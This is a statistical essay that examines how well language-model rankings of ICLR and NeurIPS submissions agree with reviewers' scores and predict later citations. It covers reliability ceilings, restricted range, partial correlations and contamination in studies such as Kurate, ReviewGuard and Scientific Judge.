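At ICLR 2025, where r was 0.327 and papers had 4.05 reviews on average, this gives the 0.663 that Huang and Zhou report. But those are final scores, and Feilian Huang argues that final scores make reviewers look more consistent than they would be with a fresh committee, because any agreement they reach in discussion counts as if it came from the paper. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) reports that at NeurIPS 2021 the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion, and that discussion barely raised the correlation.

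Huang fitted a model to ICLR 2021 scores and used it to simulate how often two committees of four reviewers would disagree. The simulated rate was 21.9%, lower than the 26.6% at NeurIPS. The gap may be due to discussion, or to chance in the area chairs' decisions, which the simulation left out. When he added as much of that chance as the data allowed, the simulated rate rose to 25.7%.

Scores from before discussion avoid this difficulty. ICLR reset its 2026 scores to their pre-discussion values when the leak of names put reviewers under pressure to change them. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.18 between two reviewers' scores for the same paper, across 112,180 pairs. By the formula above, an average of four such scores has a reliability of 0.47. *DeepInstructor* (2026) reports that, on ICLR's new even-numbered scale, about a third of reviewer pairs gave a paper the same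 rating and a fifth were at least four points apart.

Reviewers seem to agree more when they know the subject. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* cites a study of ICLR 2023 in which the correlation between two reviewers' scores was 0.36 overall, 0.24 among reviewers with low confidence, and 0.49 among the most confident. Agreement is also low outside machine learning. The same paper cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies of journal review, which put average reliability at 0.34.

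### Correcting for noise

Psychologists have a standard correction for the limit that noisy scores place on agreement. Let S be the score a paper would get if an unlimited number of reviewers from the same pool rated it and someone averaged the results. The recorded average is S plus noise. If that noise is unrelated to the model's ranking, then

correlation with recorded average = correlation with S × √reliability

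A ranking identical to S would have a correlation of √0.663, or about 0.81, with reviewers' averages, which is Huang and Zhou's ceiling for ICLR 2025. Dividing a ranking's observed correlation by this ceiling gives an estimate of its correlation with S. GPT-4o-mini's direct scores had a correlation of 0.204 with reviewers' averages across all 11,513 papers in Huang and Zhou's study, so their estimated correlation with S is 0.25. If the 2025 ceiling also applied to Kurate's direct scores, their observed correlation of 0.65 would give an estimate of 0.80.

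The ceiling depends on which papers are in the sample. Huang and Zhou's 232 papers covered the whole range of scores, and large differences between papers are easier to detect despite the noise. The ceiling there was 0.95, and the same model and method had a correlation of 0.42 with reviewers. This agreement doubled only because the papers' scores were further apart. For the same reason, AIPR's 0.60, from a sample with extra talks, cannot be compared directly with Kurate's 0.65, from a random sample.

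The correction for disagreement among reviewers is a good answer to critics who treat every low correlation as a failure of the model. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) applies this reasoning to grant applications, where reviewers also disagree a great deal, and argues that a model's agreement with experts should be judged in light of how little the experts agree with each other. But it also says that reviewers often disagree systematically, because they care about different aspects of a proposal. The correction treats all such differences as noise, even when one reviewer knows something the others do not.

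It also leaves open what S consists of. Cortes and Lawrence split the variance in NeurIPS 2014 scores into 1.28 for the part common to all reviewers of a paper, 0.24 for each reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and 1.27 for opinions specific to one reviewer and one paper. They call the common part "objective quality", but their method identifies it only as what reviewers share. They point out that two committees that chose papers by counting references would be consistent without being correct. A model that also counted references would then have a corrected correlation of 1.

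The corrected figure thus estimates how well a ranking tracks what reviewers jointly reward. It is 0.57 for both machine A and machine B.

### Why a machine can beat a single reviewer

Many studies compare a model with one human reviewer by measuring how closely each agrees with the paper's other reviewers. A model can win this comparison without being the better judge, because it rewards closeness to the average opinion, and a model can come closer to that average than the human while knowing less about the paper.

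Suppose reviewers reward novelty and thorough experiments equally, and the two are uncorrelated. Every reviewer notices both, but personal opinions vary enough that a single score has the 2025 reliability of 0.327. A machine measures thoroughness perfectly but can't detect novelty. It therefore captures half of the variation in S, the part of the scores that reviewers share, and correlates with S at √0.5, or 0.71. A single reviewer correlates with S at √0.327, or 0.57. The machine's correlation with the average of three other reviewers is 0.54, while the single reviewer's is 0.44, close to the 0.445 that Huang and Zhou measured for real reviewers.

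The machine does better on this test because it has no personal opinions, and the test always counts a reviewer's personal opinion as an error, whether or not it is one. Suppose three reviewers give a paper an 8, and a fourth gives it a 2 after finding a fatal mistake in the main proof. The fourth reviewer judged the paper best but agrees least with the others, so a machine that missed the mistake and answered 8 would look better than that reviewer.

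The Kurate benchmark also tests the human reviewer against fewer scores than Kurate. Oderbolz and Hafner compared Kurate with the average score from all of a paper's reviewers. When they tested a human reviewer, they had to leave that reviewer's score out of the average, which made it noisier. At the 2025 level of reliability, averaging four reviewers instead of three would raise the human's correlation from 0.57 to about 0.60, reducing Kurate's lead from 0.08 to about 0.05.

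Oderbolz and Hafner discuss only a bias in the other direction. In their combined ranking, the reviewer they left out may have influenced the committee's decision, which gives the human an advantage, so they conclude that their comparison understates Kurate's lead. That may be true for the combined ranking, where Kurate leads by 0.71 to 0.68. But they also use this bias to explain why Kurate's lead is larger on average scores, and the missing reviewer accounts for part of the larger lead.

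The human benchmark of 0.57 is also surprisingly high. If two reviewers of an ICLR 2026 paper correlate at only 0.18, as Baumann and colleagues found, one reviewer should correlate with the average of three others at about 0.27. Kurate's papers were a random fifth of the same conference's submissions, so sampling error can't explain a difference this large. Baumann and colleagues used ordinary correlations and Oderbolz and Hafner used rank correlations, but that choice rarely changes the result so much. Kurate's own correlation of 0.65 is also hard to reconcile with the 0.18. If the 0.18 is right, the average of four reviewers has a reliability of 0.47, and no ranking could be expected to correlate with that average above 0.68. Kurate would then be predicting the reviewers' shared opinion almost perfectly. Until someone explains the discrepancy between the two datasets, neither the 0.65 nor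 the 0.57 is a safe basis for saying how far Kurate is ahead.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* avoids the unequal comparison. It used ICLR 2027 submissions with three reviews each, picked one reviewer per paper, and compared both that reviewer and the models with the average of the other two reviewers. On 99 papers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.44 and the human reviewer 0.23. On another 119 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had correlations of 0.31 and 0.32, and the human reviewer 0.14. All three models had higher correlations than the human reviewers, but the samples were small and each 95% interval for the difference just included zero.

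These correlations look low mainly because the reviewers agree so little. Across all 36,464 submissions with three reviews, one reviewer's rating correlated with the average of the other two at just 0.20. This implies a reliability of about 0.15 for one score and 0.26 for an average of two, so even a perfect predictor of the reviewers' shared opinion would correlate with a two-reviewer average at only about 0.51. Claude Opus 5.5 came fairly close to that. If the result holds up in larger samples, the best current models can predict ICLR reviewers' collective opinion of a paper much better than a single reviewer can. That would help authors estimate a paper's chances. Whether it helps a conference choose better papers depends on what the reviewers collectively reward.

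### When imperfect reviewers make a model look worse than it is

Oderbolz and Hafner suggest that Kurate may do even better than its correlations indicate, which combines a claim about noise with a claim about bias. The claim about noise is right if it concerns how well Kurate matches the reviewers' shared opinion, because random errors in the reviewers' scores lower the observed correlation. These errors must be unrelated to Kurate's own, which is plausible when they come from which reviewers a paper happened to get.

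Bias works differently. Oderbolz and Hafner give seniority, familiarity with a subfield and the authors' reputation as examples. As with machines A and B, the correlation understates how well the model tracks quality if reviewers have a bias that the model does not share, but it can overstate this if the bias is shared. Oderbolz and Hafner consider only the first case, which favours the model. They measured neither the reviewers' bias nor the model's, so their study gives no reason to prefer one case to the other.

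Even the corrected figure leaves Kurate's correlation with quality very uncertain. Suppose the 0.80 is accurate and the reviewers' shared opinion correlates with quality at 0.71, as in the example with machines A and B. By the formula for chaining correlations, Kurate's correlation with quality could then be anything from 0.14 to 0.99. Strong agreement therefore rules out a ranking unrelated to quality, provided that reviewers collectively judge quality this well, but it doesn't show whether Kurate judges quality much worse or much better than they do.

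Baumann and colleagues also worry about replacing many reviewers with one model. They argue that reviewers' biases partly cancel when a committee combines their opinions, whereas models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. But combining opinions only cancels biases that differ between reviewers, so any taste the reviewers share still affects the committee's judgment.

### Predicting decisions from the scores behind them

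Critics of AI reviewing can also rely too heavily on agreement with the review process. Baumann and colleagues, who oppose letting current models review papers, compared how well human and AI scores predicted ICLR 2026 decisions. The AI scores came from conference reviews labelled as fully AI-generated. On 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, average human scores predicted acceptance with an AUROC of 0.822, against 0.710 for average AI scores. Baumann and colleagues take this as evidence that relying on models that all judge alike has practical drawbacks.

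Human scores help to produce acceptance decisions, since area chairs usually follow them. Feilian Huang found that a simple formula using the average and spread of a paper's scores and the year predicted ICLR decisions from 2017 to 2025 with an AUROC of 0.933. Human scores would therefore predict acceptance well even if they had nothing to do with quality.

Area chairs also saw the AI reviews, so both kinds of score had some influence on decisions. Human scores probably had more, because people wrote most of the reviews and a typical paper's human average therefore drew on more scores than its AI average. Baumann and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind. Human scores still predicted decisions better, by 0.798 to 0.751, but the gap was less than half as large. Area chairs may have caused some of the remaining gap by recognising AI-written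 reviews and discounting them. That would make AI scores worse at predicting decisions even if they tracked paper quality as closely as human scores did.

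## Are citations independent of peer review?

Citations are only partly independent of peer review. They come from researchers across a field, most of whom never reviewed the paper, and they build up over years. If a model ranking favours papers that later become well cited, that is evidence from outside the review committee. But committees decide which papers appear at leading conferences, and appearing there brings readers. Citations also depend on a paper's topic, its authors and when they posted it, and a language model may favour the same things.

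### GPT-4o mini against the ICLR 2024 committee

Zhang and colleagues tested their pairwise system on 7,158 ICLR 2024 submissions, of which the committee had accepted 2,235. They took the top 2,235 papers in GPT-4o mini's ranking and compared their average citations with those of the accepted papers.

| Who or what chose the 2,235 papers | Average citations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, pairwise ranking | 20.00 |
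| ICLR committee | 19.36 |
| GPT-4o mini, pairwise, with the committee's mix of research areas | 18.97 |
| GPT-4o mini, direct ratings | 11.41 |
| Random choice | 8.56 |

For the direct ratings, GPT-4o mini wrote three reviews of each paper and then combined them into one score. Two other small models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, also ranked the papers by pairwise comparison, and their picks averaged 18.3 and 16.8 citations respectively. All three models are far weaker than those of late 2026, so these figures don't show how well a model could rank papers now. GPT-4o mini's training data ended in October 2023, before the committee's decisions, though it may have included some of the papers as preprints.

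Zhang and colleagues measured how similar each paper's abstract was to the closest other abstract at the same conference. The model's top picks had higher similarity than the committee's at all five conferences they checked, and significantly higher at three. They interpret this as a possible bias against novel topics. But the measure reflects how crowded a paper's topic is, so a new idea about a popular problem counts as unoriginal.

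The model also favoured a small group of institutions. Ten institutions produced 37.2% of its top-tier picks at ICLR 2024, compared with 26.7% of the committee's, and the gap was wider at ICLR 2023 (43.8% against 27.0%). The prompt had no field for authors or affiliations, so the model may have been responding to something that papers from large laboratories have in common, such as bigger experiments. It also favoured applied work, accepting 56% of robotics papers and 12% of learning theory papers, compared with the committee's 32% and 50%.

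### How much came from papers that both chose?

The model's list and the committee's list share 918 papers. The model's list also includes 1,317 papers that the committee rejected or the authors withdrew, and it omits 1,317 that the committee accepted. It therefore contains 41% of the papers the committee accepted. Zhang and colleagues call this roughly on par with the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which the second committee accepted 48% of the papers the first had accepted.

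That comparison doesn't account for chance. A random list of 2,235 papers would have included 31% of the committee's choices. At NeurIPS the figure was about 22%, because each committee accepted a smaller share of its papers. The second NeurIPS committee's agreement with the first was about a third of the way from chance to perfect, and GPT-4o mini's agreement with its committee was about a seventh of the way.

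The 918 shared papers count equally towards both averages, so the model's lead over the committee comes entirely from the papers they disagreed about. That lead is 0.64 citations per paper, or about 1,430 in total, which a single famous paper could account for. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which describes a reviewing model trained partly on citations, lists highly cited papers that a conference had first rejected, including MMBench, with 1,618 citations. However, Zhang and colleagues found that higher-ranked papers also had higher median citations, so a few famous papers do not explain the whole pattern.

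The published averages do not reveal how the model's total divides between the shared papers and its own finds. If random choice gives the average for all submissions, as it should apart from sampling error, then the papers that the committee did not accept averaged 3.66 citations. Many different breakdowns fit that figure and the others. Here are two of them:

| Group | Papers | Average citations, case 1 | Average citations, case 2 |
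|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by both | 918 | 33.0 | 42.0 |
| Chosen by the model only | 1,317 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| Chosen by the committee only | 1,317 | 9.8 | 3.5 |
| Chosen by neither | 3,606 | 1.0 | 3.3 |

In case 1, the rejected papers that the model found attracted eleven times as many citations as the other rejected papers. In case 2, they attracted only 1.4 times as many. The shared papers account for 68% of the model's citation total in the first case and 86% in the second. The most extreme breakdowns that fit the averages give shares of 60% and 97%.

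Zhang and colleagues could settle this with data they already have, by reporting average and median citations for each of the four groups. The most useful comparison is between the 1,317 papers that only the model chose and the 3,606 that neither chose. The conference accepted none of these papers, so acceptance could not explain a difference in their citations.

In every breakdown that fits the averages, the accepted papers that the model also chose averaged at least 29 citations, and those it did not choose averaged at most 12.6. Agreement with the committee alone would not have produced this gap. A list of 918 accepted papers and 1,317 rejected ones, picked at random from each group, would have averaged about 10 citations. GPT-4o mini's ranking therefore held information about future citations that the committee's decisions did not, though that information may or may not concern quality.

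### How acceptance affects citations

Acceptance gives a paper a place in the proceedings, a poster or talk at the conference, and prestige. *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations* (2019) suggests that a researcher choosing between two equally suitable references may prefer the one from the better-known journal. Rejection delays papers while their authors revise and resubmit them, and some authors give up. Reviewers' suggestions may also improve the papers that are eventually published.

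Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) found in *An Open Review of OpenReview* that reviewers' scores for ICLR 2020 papers had a rank correlation of 0.46 with citations per day since the paper went online. The correlation was 0.17 among posters and 0.22 among rejected and withdrawn papers. They concluded that conference exposure explained most of the overall correlation, because high-scoring papers were accepted and then gained citations from appearing at the conference.

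Part of the drop is arithmetic, because correlations are lower among papers with similar scores. Statisticians call this restricted range. If the overall correlation is r, and scores in a group are u times as spread out as scores overall, the correlation within the group should be about

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If ICLR had accepted the top 27% of papers strictly by score, scores followed a bell curve, and acceptance had no effect on citations, the overall correlation of 0.46 would fall to about 0.14 among posters and 0.35 among rejected papers. Restricted range can therefore account for the low correlation among posters, but not for all of the drop among rejected papers, where the observed correlation is 0.22. An overall correlation of about 0.30 would be enough to produce that 0.22, so acceptance may have raised the overall correlation from 0.30 to 0.46. This is a rough estimate, since scores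 might also predict citations better at one end of the scale than at the other.

*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) compares citations of accepted and rejected papers. Of the papers that authors had ranked highly among their own submissions, the accepted ones averaged 27.36 citations over 16 months and the rejected ones 12.41, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was almost the same for low-ranked papers. *Do top conferences contain well cited papers or junk?* (2019) found a similar gap between talks and posters at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, where the median talk from 2008 had more than twice the citations of the median poster. Both ratios probably overstate the effect of the committees' decisions on citations, because committees presumably recognise some of the papers that would have done well anyway.

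Measuring the effect of acceptance on citations requires papers that differ only in the decision. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) points out that a conference could run a randomised trial by accepting some papers by lot. NeurIPS came close in 2014, when two committees disagreed on 43 papers. But the organisers accepted every paper that either committee had accepted, so none of the 43 was rejected. If they had chosen at random which committee's decision to follow for each paper, they would have run a small trial of acceptance.

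The next best option is to compare papers just above and just below the acceptance threshold. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) counts 10,416 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025, 4,922 of them accepted, whose average scores were within half a standard deviation of the point where acceptance was as likely as rejection. That is plenty of papers, but the band is too wide to treat decisions within it as random, since the chance of acceptance rises from about 12% at its lower edge to 86% at its upper edge. Even among papers with equal scores, area chairs choose the ones they think are better. Tran and colleagues also found that area chairs favoured papers from the ten top-ranked universities by the equivalent of 0.15 points, and such papers might attract more citations regardless of the decision.

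Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, compares research projects on either side of a funding cut-off. An American health institute briefly relaxed its cut-off and funded 165 projects that would normally have missed it, alongside 458 that met it. The two groups had statistically indistinguishable citation impact per million dollars, though Wang cautions that this does not prove them equal. If projects below the cut-off do about as well once funded, much of the usual difference in outcomes near the cut-off may come from the funding decision.

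There is also evidence that visibility alone raises citations. In *Position: AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues matched more than 8,000 papers that two popular social-media accounts had shared over five years with similar papers the accounts had not shared. Over 95% of the shared papers had no citations when they were shared. They found that sharing significantly increased citations. Matching can miss whatever made the account holders choose a paper, but this study comes closer to isolating the effect of attention than a comparison of accepted and rejected papers does.

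These effects put a model at a disadvantage whenever it selects a paper that the committee rejected. Suppose that acceptance doubles citations. If the conference had accepted the 1,317 papers that only GPT-4o mini selected, the model's average would have been 26.4 in case 1 of the table above and 22.7 in case 2, instead of 20.00. Zhang and colleagues make this argument for their system, and it is fair.

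The same effects improve a model's score on citations when it agrees with the committee. Suppose a committee accepted papers at random and acceptance doubled their citations. A ranking that predicted the committee's choices would pick papers with twice the citations of the rest without measuring their quality. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this circularity makes it hard to establish "a truly independent measure of quality". Citations would give too much credit to a ranking that repeated the committee's mistakes and too little to one that corrected them.

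### Other reasons for citing a paper

A paper on a crowded topic has more potential citers, so citation counts overrate a ranking that favors crowded topics, as GPT-4o mini's apparently did. When Zhang and colleagues made the model choose the same number of papers from each research area as the committee had, the average citation count of its choices fell from 20.00 to 18.97, slightly below the committee's. They used only 20 broad areas, so the adjustment does not correct for differences between topics within an area. The same problem affects *ReviewGuard*'s examples of rejected papers that became famous. *ReviewGuard* acknowledges that most of them are about language models and vision, and that they do not show the original reviewers were mistaken.

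Well-known authors attract citations too, which again makes a model that favours their institutions look better than it is. Looking only at preprints would remove the conference's influence on citations but not the influence of the authors' fame. *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) found that citations were distributed more unequally among preprints than among journal articles. Without a journal's name to go by, readers may rely more on the authors' names.

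Papers posted online early also tend to get more citations. *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (Feldman, Lo and Ammar, 2018) studied papers accepted at leading computer-science conferences. Papers posted before acceptance had 65% more citations in the following year than those posted afterwards, after adjusting for the authors' influence, the venue and the time online. The authors stress that this is not a causal estimate, since people may post their best work early. If a model's ranking is unrelated to whatever makes authors post early, posting dates only add noise, which makes the ranking look worse than it is. If the model gives higher ranks to papers from groups that post early, posting dates make its ranking look better than it is. If a model's training data includes a preprint and the discussion of it, its ranking may simply reflect how the paper was received.

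Papers can also be useful without being original. Researchers cite a dataset or benchmark each time they use it, and one example is MMBench, a benchmark for models that handle images and text. Such citations are good evidence of usefulness but poor evidence of new ideas, so whether they bias the test depends on what the developer says the ranking measures.

Model scores and citation counts may both be biased toward conventional work. In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) used several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to score papers from OpenReview. Scores from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a correlation of 0.21 with citations after five years, compared with 0.14 for human scores. However, they also had a correlation of −0.21 with disruption, compared with −0.09 for human scores. Disruption is high when later papers cite a work without citing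 what it built on. Papers with conventional combinations of references tended to have higher model scores and lower human scores. A shared bias toward conventional work would give model scores and citation counts a common error that doesn't come from reviewers.

Contamination may also explain part of the model's lead over human reviewers on citations, since papers with five years of citations appeared long before OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b.

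Papers that change a field's direction and papers that fit into it can both attract citations. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Fan Huang (2026) used the citation network of 36,113 ICLR submissions to measure how far the work that followed each paper departed from the work before it. Reviewers' scores had essentially no correlation with this measure (0.005 at most). Huang also asked GPT-4o mini to rate each paper's potential for disruption from its title and abstract. Those ratings were slightly worse than guessing at identifying the 2% of papers that other ICLR papers cited most, with an AUROC of 0.42. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the same model read whole papers in pairs and chose the better of each pair, and its choices did identify well-cited papers. The question and the text given to a model thus heavily affect what its judgments predict.

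### Why reviewers' scores barely predict citations among accepted papers

Cortes and Lawrence, who organised the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, followed up the conference's papers seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' average scores correlated at 0.051 (standard error 0.049) with the logarithm of citations. Among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they could trace, most of which had appeared elsewhere, the correlation was 0.22 (standard error 0.038). The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

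Srinivasan and Morgenstern (2021), in *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review*, think restricted range is the likely reason for the low figure. By the formula above, if the conference had accepted papers strictly by score, the correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would imply about 0.29 across all submissions and about 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed 0.051 is nearly two standard errors below 0.15, allowing for the uncertainty in both correlations. Restricted range therefore explains a good part of the weak correlation among accepted papers. The rest could be chance, or reviewers may be worse at telling strong papers apart than weak ones.

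Evidence from rejected papers suggests that reviewers' scores contain some information about future citations. Wang studied 10,625 submissions that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024 and asked which ones a conference with 10% more places should have accepted. The papers with the highest average scores ended up 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than papers picked for having one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, a method that did about as well as random selection. ICLR rejected all of these papers, so acceptance there cannot explain the difference. Peer review may still explain part of it, because the higher-scoring papers may have been more likely to get into the next conference.

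Two other ratings did predict citations among the accepted NeurIPS papers. Reviewers' judgments of whether a paper might have a major impact had a correlation of 0.16 with citations. Their confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because clearly written papers are easier both to review and to use. The committee had selected papers mainly on the quality score, which removed much of that score's variation but less of the variation in confidence. The higher correlation for confidence therefore doesn't show that it is a better guide than the quality score.

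Comparing a model ranking with reviewers on published papers alone can mislead in the same way. Suppose a model's scores had a correlation of 0.15 with the citations of accepted NeurIPS papers. That is three times the correlation for the reviewers' scores, but it is also what we would expect from the reviewers' scores if they predicted citations equally well throughout the range. The model's scores would have lost less of their variation because the conference did not use them to choose the papers. A fair comparison therefore has to include the rejected papers.

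Many rejected papers are hard to include, however, because they cannot be matched to a citation record. Huang and Zhou could match only 70% of their 232 test papers, and most of the others were submissions that ICLR had not accepted and that had not been posted as preprints. Wang's results cover 69.8% of the eligible rejections. If a model rated a paper highly but its authors gave up on it after the rejection, citations cannot be used to check that rating.

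Even a complete record would not show how well reviewers judge quality. NeurIPS asked reviewers to rate impact separately because a technically strong paper may generate little follow-up research. If a reviewer gives such a paper a high score or a model ranks it near the top, a citation test counts that as an error, even though neither has made a mistake.

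## Does a model ranking predict anything that reviewers missed?

A model ranking is useful to a committee that already has reviewers' scores if, among papers with equal scores, those the model ranks higher turn out better. Researchers test this by holding reviewer scores fixed and measuring whether the ranking still predicts some later outcome. Psychologists call this added predictive power incremental validity.

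The standard tool is the partial correlation. Let M be the model's scores, H the reviewers' average scores and C the outcome, such as citations. The partial correlation of M and C, with H held fixed, is

(r(M,C) − r(M,H) × r(H,C)) / √((1 − r(M,H)²)(1 − r(H,C)²))

The product r(M,H) × r(H,C) is the correlation the model's ranking would have with the outcome if the two were related only through the reviewers' scores. Subtracting it leaves the correlation that those scores don't explain, and the denominator rescales the result to between −1 and 1.

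### Five scoring methods and 126 papers

Huang and Zhou applied this test to GPT-4o-mini's scores for their ICLR 2025 sample, using citations they collected in August 2026. Besides direct scoring and Elo, they tried group rating, anchor rating and a Swiss tournament. In group rating, the model scores five randomly chosen papers in one prompt. In anchor rating, the model also sees three similar older papers with their review scores. A Swiss tournament repeatedly pairs papers with similar records so far.

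Group ratings had a correlation of 0.380 with citations and 0.242 with reviewers' scores, and reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.568 with citations. Agreement with reviewers accounts for 0.242 × 0.568, or 0.137, of the 0.380. Dividing the remaining 0.243 by 0.799, the normalizing term in the partial correlation formula, gives a correlation of 0.304 between group ratings and citations after controlling for reviewers' scores. An ideal weighting of reviewers' scores and group ratings would have a correlation of about 0.62 with citations, compared with 0.568 for reviewers' scores alone.

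The same calculation reduces Elo's correlation from 0.308 to 0.140, because Elo's ranking agreed more with the reviewers (0.353). The remaining correlation could be chance. Direct scoring's correlation falls from 0.238 to 0.090.

Huang and Zhou also looked at accepted and rejected papers separately:

| Source of the scores | All 126 papers | 74 accepted | 34 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 0.568 | 0.430 | 0.408 |
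| Group rating | 0.380 | 0.330 | 0.420 |
| Elo | 0.308 | 0.101 | 0.410 |
| Direct scoring | 0.238 | 0.084 | 0.120 |
| Swiss tournament | 0.165 | −0.019 | 0.399 |
| Anchor rating | 0.052 | −0.082 | −0.033 |

They conclude that group rating is the only method that ranks papers within the accepted pool, while the others at best separate likely acceptances from likely rejections. The samples are too small to confirm this. The standard errors are about 0.12 for accepted papers and 0.17 for rejected ones, so even Elo's 0.101 and 0.410 may not really differ.

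The 126 papers are not a random sample of the original 232. Huang and Zhou could match 163 papers to a citation record, but only 135 of those had a DOI, the permanent identifier they needed to date the citations. Of those 135, 126 had at least one citation and a complete set of model scores. Another 26 papers had citations and scores but no DOI. The sample also leaves out papers that nobody cited, which a ranking that predicts citations should place at the bottom.

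The choice of database also affected the result. An earlier version of the analysis used a different source from March 2026, which had missed most of the citations. It listed 57% of the papers as uncited, compared with 8% in the new data for the same cut-off date. In that version, Elo had a correlation of 0.201 with citations and reviewers had 0.189, which looked like a tie, but the tie disappeared with the better data.

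The table contains 18 correlations, and with that many tests some will look significant by chance. The result for group rating is still significant after the usual correction, which multiplies its p-value of 0.0006 by 18 to give 0.011. But the group ratings are averages of three runs, while the other methods had one run each. On all 232 papers, ratings from the three runs correlated with reviewers' scores at 0.295, 0.278 and 0.343, and the averaged ratings correlated at 0.388. If averaging helped as much with citations, a single run would correlate with them at about 0.30, no better than Elo. Its partial correlation would be about 0.24, which would not be significant after the correction. Huang and Zhou call the finding a direction worth testing.

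Reviewers' lead over every method in the table is also partly due to the sample, whose reviewer scores are unusually spread out. If the scores were as close together as they are across the whole conference, the reviewers' 0.568 would be roughly 0.35. The partial correlation avoids this problem because it compares papers with equal reviewer scores.

The best method depends on the reference measure. The five methods rank in three different orders when judged by agreement with reviewers, with citations and with ICLR's decisions. A developer who tries several methods and reports whichever measure favours one of them will therefore nearly always have a positive result.

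### Passing the test through imitation or memory

A ranking can add information to one panel's scores without capturing anything that reviewers in general missed. Suppose two panels from the same pool score the same papers, each with the reliability of 0.663 that Huang and Zhou estimate for ICLR 2025, and each panel's scores have a correlation of 0.49 with citations. The second panel's scores then have a partial correlation of 0.25 with citations, holding the first panel's scores fixed. The second panel has the same tastes and blind spots as the first, but its random errors are different, so its scores help correct the first panel's random errors.

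A model that imitates reviewers well would pass for the same reason. We can test whether a ranking adds anything to the reviewers' shared opinion by correcting both of the reviewers' correlations for noise, as before, and putting the results back into the formula. Huang and Zhou's ceiling of 0.951 for the full sample of 232 implies a reliability of 0.90, which gives a partial correlation of 0.29 for group rating and 0.12 for Elo. At a reliability of 0.663, the partial correlation is 0.25 for group rating and 0.01 for Elo. The reliability for these 126 papers is unknown, but group rating seems to contain information that more reviewers would not have supplied, while Elo may not.

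Contamination can also look like added information. In the study by Akella and colleagues, models' scores had a correlation of only about 0.15 with reviewers' scores. If that holds for gpt-oss-120b, its correlation with citations falls only from 0.21 to about 0.19 after controlling for reviewers' scores, so nearly all of it would count as added information. But some of it may arise because the model learned in training which papers became famous.

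### Scientific Judge, a model trained on citations

Developers can look for what reviewers missed by training a model on papers' later citations instead of on reviews. Tong, Li and colleagues (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, 2026) did this with a model called Scientific Judge, using 720,341 pairs of papers, 83% of them in physics. The papers in each pair came from the same subfield and a similar date, and their citation counts differed by at least eight and by at least 30% of the higher count. The model received both papers' titles, abstracts and dates, reasoned about which had more citations, and got a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

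Tong and colleagues tested each pair twice, swapping the order of the papers, and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%. Their best model, a trained version of the open-weight Qwen3-30B, scored 82.7% on 1,000 pairs, up from 69.7% before training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training. A general model from early 2026 could therefore predict relative citations almost as well as one trained for the task, although it may have memorized some of the papers.

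The trained model scored 83.1% on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, all published after the training papers. It scored 81.4% on the 194 pairs published between September and December, up from 69.6% before training. Those papers came out after Qwen3-30B's release, so memory of them can't explain the result. Training may still have given the model some hindsight about topics, because the training citations appear to date from December 2025 and so reflect what people were citing that year.

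All these accuracies depend on how Tong and colleagues chose the pairs. In the 1,000-pair test, one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. The result is weak evidence of how accurate the model would be on harder pairs, such as a paper with 40 citations and one with 30.

The effect of choosing clear-cut pairs is easiest to calculate for another of their tests, in which the trained model picked the paper with the higher review score in 88.5% of 611 ICLR pairs. Tong and colleagues had first removed the papers whose reviewers disagreed most or were least confident, and then kept only papers from the top and bottom tenths by rating. The papers in a typical pair were 6.1 points apart on a ten-point scale. Average scores at ICLR 2025 had a standard deviation of 1.16, so that gap is more than five standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve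 and have a correlation of r, a model orders two papers that are d standard deviations apart correctly with probability

Φ(rd / √(2(1 − r²)))

where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point. A correlation of only 0.31 is enough to get 88.5% of these pairs right. The same model would get just 60% of randomly chosen pairs right. This is a rough conversion, and the requirement to answer correctly in both orders means that the true correlation is probably somewhat higher. But the 88.5% is compatible with fairly weak agreement with reviewers.

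None of these tests measures how much information a model ranking adds to reviewer scores, because none holds those scores fixed. Tong and colleagues could do so by pairing ICLR papers with equal review scores but very different citation counts.

### ReviewGuard and the papers that conferences rejected

ReviewGuard comes closer to testing what reviewers missed, because its main test uses papers that a conference rejected and another venue later published. Its developers trained Qwen2-7B, a small open-weight model from 2024, on 16,861 papers with their reviews and scores to produce what they call the Expert model. They then trained it further on the citations of 5,567 accepted papers. Each paper's target rating was its citation count divided by 5, up to a maximum of 10. The model's reward fell by 1.8 for every point its rating differed from the target, and it got a bonus of 4 for giving at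 least a 7 to a paper with more than 150 citations.

*ReviewGuard* reports a correlation of 0.776 with citations among the 1,000 most cited of these rejected papers, compared with 0.492 for reviewers' ratings and 0.681 for the Expert model. Across all 2,365 papers, ReviewGuard's correlation was 0.612.

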